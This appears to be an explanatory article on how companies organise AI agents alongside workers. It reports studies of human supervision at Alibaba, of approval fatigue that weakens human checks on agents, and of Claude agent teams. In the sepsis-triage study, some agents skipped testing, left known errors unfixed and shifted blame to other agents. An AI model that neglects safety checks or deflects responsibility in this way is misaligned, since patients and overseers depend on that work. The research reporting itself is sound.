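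The same experiment came close to testing whether what people call AI affects their work. In a second task, some employees learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while others learned Copilot's features as they would any other software's. The first group's best documents were better than the second's. However, the first group also practiced refining requests, which could explain the difference regardless of the label.

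The words given to a model can affect its work with people. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) varied the agent's personality in the advertising experiment with a single line of its instructions. The effect depended on the human partner. For example, ads by extraverted people were noticeably worse when the instructions made the agent conscientious. A chart entry changes what colleagues read about an agent, but the agent will behave the same unless somebody also changes its instructions or gives it the chart to read.

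### When a supervisor has to take over

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested assigning a human supervisor to every conversation handled by an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment, which ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an agent on routine chats while handling harder ones themselves. The rest handled all chats without the agent.

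Routine chats became 17% shorter for the workers with an agent, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The next table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
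| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software handed over a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Supervisors could rescue a chat when the agent had run into a technical problem, but they did much worse once the customer was frustrated. They also tried less hard in those chats, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors saw little chance of recovery by then. The handover came later in these chats, so an earlier warning might have helped. Alibaba could not randomly decide which chats went wrong, so part of the difference may be that angry customers are harder to satisfy.

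Each of these chats had a named person in charge, so naming a supervisor did not by itself ensure that person made an effort. Pay may be part of the reason. Workers earned a quality bonus on the harder chats, but Wang and colleagues describe pay for the routine ones as depending only on how many they handled. If so, a supervisor who rescued a conversation earned no more than one who let it fail.

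Supervising the agent unexpectedly led workers to give the harder chats more of their attention, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. This affects whether a company's org chart should make supervising agents a separate job. Separate supervisors may notice trouble sooner, but they will spend all day with unhappy customers and may forget how to do the work themselves. If workers do both jobs, the harder chats benefit, but some takeovers come too late. Wang and colleagues described this choice but did not test the separate job. Alibaba's agent is also two years old, and workers would presumably need to take over from a current one less often.

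### Why an approver may stop checking

Human checks could weaken as agents need fewer rescues. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the attention that oversight requires. An approver has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and the text it produces, which arrive faster than anyone can read. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after enough routine requests, people develop "approval fatigue" and approve without looking closely.

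If an agent makes 100 requests a day and two of them are bad, someone who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time. If the agent improves until only one request in a thousand is bad, the approver will see a bad one about every two working weeks and will have had little practice at recognising it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described as an irony of automation that more reliable machines leave their operators less prepared to take over. The same problem could arise at Block, where a human makes the final decision on code changes.

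One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The distinction is fair, but their position paper draws on older automation research and users' own accounts. They did not track whether approvers' checking got worse over months. The Alibaba experiment also complicates the argument, because handing routine chats to an agent helped workers concentrate on other chats.

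Most of their remedies are easy enough to try anyway. A company can enforce breaks, rotate people between approving and doing the work, and group related actions so that an approver makes one careful decision instead of 20 hurried ones. It can also choose approvers who don't benefit when the work goes through. Another useful warning sign is review time that keeps falling while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean people have stopped reading. Tracking review time would help a company such as BNY interpret a high approval rate, but it is also a form of surveillance.

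### Why naming one agent helped when telling all of them did not

Agents working together can also leave problems for one another to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. No people took part, and all the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

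In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, the software had to treat at least 27 people, so even perfect choices would cost

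(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. A second task, recommending news articles, set a limit on misinformation against a target for views. The table shows how far teams fell below a single agent on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis, points below a single agent | News, points below a single agent |
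|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a more capable model does not guarantee a safer team. In ten further tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

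The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some agents decided that the fault was in someone else's part of the job. These lapses statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap.

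Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the teams. The next table gives the average gain in the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught.

| Change to the team | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| A written safety specification from the manager agent | 15.2 |
| One coding agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
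| Both the specification and the safety lead | 31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The safety lead had the same responsibility, but only one agent held that role, and it could change any file in the project. In the news task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, while the lead and the specification together added 8.5.

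The ordinary team had a simple org chart, with one manager and eight direct reports, but it still let problems through. In the sepsis task, giving one member a specific duty and the authority to carry it out helped most. A company could include that duty in an agent's entry on its org chart, but listing only the agent's name and manager would not be enough.

This applies to people only up to a point, because a human safety lead gets tired and has other work, and the researchers tested only Claude models. A higher safety score also means treating more patients who don't have sepsis, so the teams that scored badly had partly made a different choice about how much unnecessary treatment to accept.

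Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in 1,482 sessions with AI agents and simulated people. Adding members without coordinating them could make a team perform worse. Teams did better with a shared memory and a designated member who had to approve certain actions, especially teams of three. Block's Buzz launched with a shared record but without finished approval gates.

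### The missing comparison

None of these researchers varied whether an agent was on an org chart. Ju and Aral did not tell people whether their partner was human, though 94.5% of those working with the agent guessed correctly. They suggest an experiment that tells some people and not others. That would still test only the effect of knowing that a partner is AI, and everyone at a company that lists agents presumably knows that already.

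A better test would separate the effect of listing an agent on the chart from the effect of the duties that often come with it. A company could give the same agent to many similar teams and list it on the chart in half of them. Within each half, it could give some teams an owner for the agent, with written duties, authority over the agent and time to check its work, and give the others only a named contact. If the owners improved the work equally in both halves, the chart would only be a convenient record. If teams with a listed agent missed more errors even when they had such an owner, the company would have good reason to keep its agents off the chart.
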